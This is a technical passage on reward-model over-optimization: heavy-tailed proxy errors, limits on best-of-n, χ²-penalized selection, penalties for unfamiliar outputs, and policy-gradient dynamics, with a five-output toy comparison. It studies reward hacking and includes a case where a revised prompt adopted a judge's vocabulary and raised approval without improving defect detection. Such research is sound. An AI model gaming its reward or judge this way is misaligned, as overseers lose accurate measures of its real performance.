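Because $X$ and $V$ are independent, tilting by the proxy changes the distribution of quality exactly as tilting by quality alone would. The only harm is that some of the KL divergence comes from shifting the error instead of improving quality.

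This result requires the error to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is correct on average at every level of quality and still fails. Quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 if quality is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from outputs in the middle range, because only those have errors. As the score threshold rises, average quality therefore levels off instead of continuing to improve. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, the top of that range.

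Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, to find out which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama 2 chat model were approximately normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

Samples of this size reveal little about errors rarer than one in 10,000, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings by swapping tokens. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Its negative log probability was 1,340 nats over 133 tokens, which makes it about as unlikely as a string whose tokens were each chosen at random from 24,000 options. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain only 0.02 points of reward. Errors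 of this kind are much too small to outweigh a KL penalty, though a more thorough search might find larger ones.

These results leave over-optimization unexplained, because light-tailed, independent errors should not cause it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors are not independent of quality. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

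Developers can rule out infinite tails by limiting the reward to a fixed range. If the error then lies in an interval of width $M$, a KL divergence of $K$ changes the average error by at most $M\sqrt{K/2}$ (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*). At 0.02 nats, the change is at most a tenth of the interval's width. At 2 nats, the bound equals the full width and no longer guarantees anything, and even the useful summarizers of 2020 reached far higher divergences.

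### Why more draws eventually hurt

Even bounded errors can make best-of-n worse as $n$ grows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model by its root mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the base model's samples. Best-of-n makes no output more than $n$ times as probable as it is under the base model, so the mean squared error on the outputs it selects is at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and their average error is at most $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. This limit rises with $n$ because selection can concentrate on the outputs that the reward model misjudges.

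More draws also make it likelier that a good output is among the candidates. How many draws this takes depends on the base model's coverage of good outputs. If $\pi^*$ is a policy we would like to match, its coverage coefficient is

$$C=\sum_y\pi^*(y)\,\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, and $\pi^*$ returns only those correct answers in their original proportions. Then $C=20$. A larger value means that the base model rarely produces what $\pi^*$ does. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most

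$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$$

With $C=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is smallest near $n=700$. At $n=10{,}000$ the second term alone is 1, the full range of the reward. They also construct cases in which the loss grows roughly as $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, so the decline is not just an artefact of a loose bound.

No method that only samples from the base model and scores the results can guarantee a shortfall much below $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$. Best-of-n doesn't always reach this bound. In some cases with good coverage, its shortfall is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ even with the best choice of $n$, or about 0.05 instead of 0.01 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. This happens because raising $n$ to find better answers also increases the exposure to errors.

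### Linear instead of exponential reweighting

Huang and colleagues avoid this by replacing the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the probability ratio and one:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac12\sum_y\pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right)^2$$

A large ratio now counts by its square, not its logarithm. The optimum of reward minus β times this penalty is

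$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\left\{\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\}$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Outputs that score below $\lambda$ disappear, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. With rewards between 0 and 1, no output can become more than $1+1/\beta$ times as probable. At β = 0.05 that is a factor of 21, whereas the exponential weights of two outputs can differ by a factor of $e^{20}$, or 485 million.

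In the example with A, B and C, making C rarer gives much more protection under the χ² penalty than under the KL penalty. Reducing C's base probability from 2% to one in a million lowers the β at which C overtakes A by only a factor of four under the KL penalty, but by a factor of about 20,000 under the χ² penalty, from 0.0008 to 0.00000004.

Huang and colleagues apply the χ² penalty without training. They draw many outputs, estimate $\lambda$ from their scores, and go through the outputs in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. They call this inference-time pessimism, because it treats high scores on rare outputs as doubtful. For a fixed β, drawing more outputs does not weaken the method's guarantee.

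They compared it with best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a small Microsoft model to write the answers. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to that model's ordinary samples.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

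The χ² method helped most with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the stronger ones. Huang and colleagues used the best β for each setting, which favours their method. Many of the differences in their tests were not statistically significant, which they suspect is because the answers were simply right or wrong. All correct answers then have the same ratio in $\pi^*$, and they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is already close to optimal in such cases.

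### Penalizing individual outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the χ² method too conservative because it penalizes all unusual outputs equally, including good ones. They instead estimate how unfamiliar each output is to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary samples from the language model. The network predicts poorly on outputs unlike those samples, so they subtract a constant multiple of its squared error from the reward and choose the output with the highest adjusted reward.

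They trained this network only on samples for GSM8K, then tested it on GSM8K, on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500), and on a broad set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). The table shows the highest accuracy reached at any number of draws and the accuracy at 512 draws, in percent.

| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, 512 draws | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, 512 draws | BBH-Hard, peak | BBH-Hard, 512 draws |
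|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus prediction error | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Smallest prediction error only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Removing unfamiliar outputs prevented most of the decline, which is fairly direct evidence that the harmful selections were atypical. On the two sets outside the network's training, ignoring the reward altogether worked best. Choosing the most familiar output resembles MBR decoding in this respect. The reward model was weak, though, and a better one would presumably add more.

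The features used to measure unfamiliarity also matter. When Yu and colleagues had the small network predict a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 draws never exceeded 74.9%.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between bold and cautious selection for each prompt. They rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and estimate how densely samples cluster near the maximum. They model the share of samples within $u$ of the maximum as $u^{1/\kappa}$. This share is 32% for $u=0.01$ and $\kappa=4$, but only 0.01% for the same $u$ and $\kappa=\tfrac12$.

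When many outputs score near the top, Hsu and colleagues' method uses nearly linear weights, because the reward is a poor guide to which of them is best. They call this case heavy-tailed, but it is unrelated to the enormous errors that Kwa and colleagues describe. When high scores are rare, the method uses nearly exponential weights to avoid missing an excellent answer. Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, for a range of language and reward models. But the method uses only the proxy scores, which don't show whether a rare high scorer is excellent or overrated.

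### Errors that training never reaches

The examples with tilted distributions assume that training gets close to its optimum. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that errors on improbable outputs hardly matter to policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. In the simplest version of their model, each output $y$ has its own adjustable score $\theta_y$, which determines its probability and changes at the rate

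$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-E_\pi[r]\big)$$

The gradient weights an output's reward advantage by the output's probability, so the probability of a rare output barely changes even if its reward is far too high. This is true even with exact gradients, which account for every output. Real training estimates gradients from samples, and such an output with a probability of one in a billion has only a 1% chance of appearing in ten million samples.

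More generally, they compare training on the proxy with training on the true reward, starting from the same model. Suppose the two rewards differ only on outputs with a total initial probability of at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest error, $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector that describes an output, and $T$ is the training time, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. Until time $T$, the probabilities that the two trained models assign to any set of outputs then differ by at most $\delta$.

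The proof assumes a single prompt, a finite list of outputs, exact gradients, very small steps, and output scores that are linear in fixed features. The largest fault probability the guarantee covers also shrinks exponentially with training time. For $B=1$, $\Delta=2$ and $\delta=0.01$, it covers a one-in-a-billion fault only until $T=1.6$. The fault does not necessarily spread after that. If outputs share no features and all the others earn the same reward, a fault with initial probability $q$ and an advantage of one point takes about $1/q$ units of time to dominate, which is a billion units for this fault.

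Rare outputs took over in several of the cases described earlier, but those cases do not meet the assumptions. The reward errors behind the strange summaries of 2020 probably weren't confined to improbable text, since a similar reward model often preferred a good summary with a pointless question added. Training could then make a slightly odd style common, then an odder one, without needing to sample the final style from the original model. OpenAI's goblins were unusual but common enough to appear in training samples. In the "textt" experiment, the objective ranked given answers instead of sampling new ones, and one shift in the model's internal state changed the scores of tokens in every context. When outputs share features like this, rewarding some of them can make a rare one more probable.

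Shang and colleagues also tested whether these ideas help predict which reward model will train a language model best. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and used another reward model as the gold standard. Giving less weight to ranking errors on improbable outputs did not consistently improve the prediction. Ignoring errors on outputs that scored below the language model's average usually did, because training reduces the probability of such outputs anyway. Even then, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4.

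Some errors in the reward even speed up learning. If a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one, training on the true reward can stall at the mediocre answer for a very long time. A reward that scores the mediocre answer too low avoids this delay.

### Training, selection and prompting on five outputs

Revising a prompt to raise a score is another form of optimization. Wahi cites a production system in which a revised prompt adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary, raising the rate at which the judge approved the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

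Wahi compares prompting with training and selection in a model with five outputs, which is small enough to calculate everything exactly. The comparison uses two proxies, one that overrates rare outputs and one that overrates the most common output.

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Proxy with rare fault | Proxy with common fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
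| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The tilted distribution represents training, with β no lower than 0.05, and best-of-n with up to 4,096 draws represents selection. For prompting, each output has a fixed number, increasing from a to e, and the "prompt" can multiply each output's probability by an exponential of its number, up to a limit. This is a simple model of a method that can move outputs only in certain directions, and Wahi does not suggest that real prompts work like this. The next table shows the average true quality at each method's strongest setting.

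| Method | Quality with rare fault | Quality with common fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Training | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Selection | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Prompting | 0.603 | 0.042 |

With the rare fault, training and selection first improve quality and then reduce it. Quality peaks at 0.666 with training and at 0.680 with selection from eight draws. With selection from 100 draws, it falls to 0.290, below the base model. Prompting can't concentrate on output e alone, so it still does well at its strongest setting.

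With the common fault, training and selection don't improve quality even at first. Best-of-two already lowers it from 0.309 to 0.179. Prompting also fails, because its limited range includes a shift toward output a. Best-of-$n$ can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of $n$, but that limit doesn't help here because half of the samples already have the fault, and a factor of two is enough to give it to all of them. A model that always returns a has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the base model, compared with 5.3 nats for one that always returns e.
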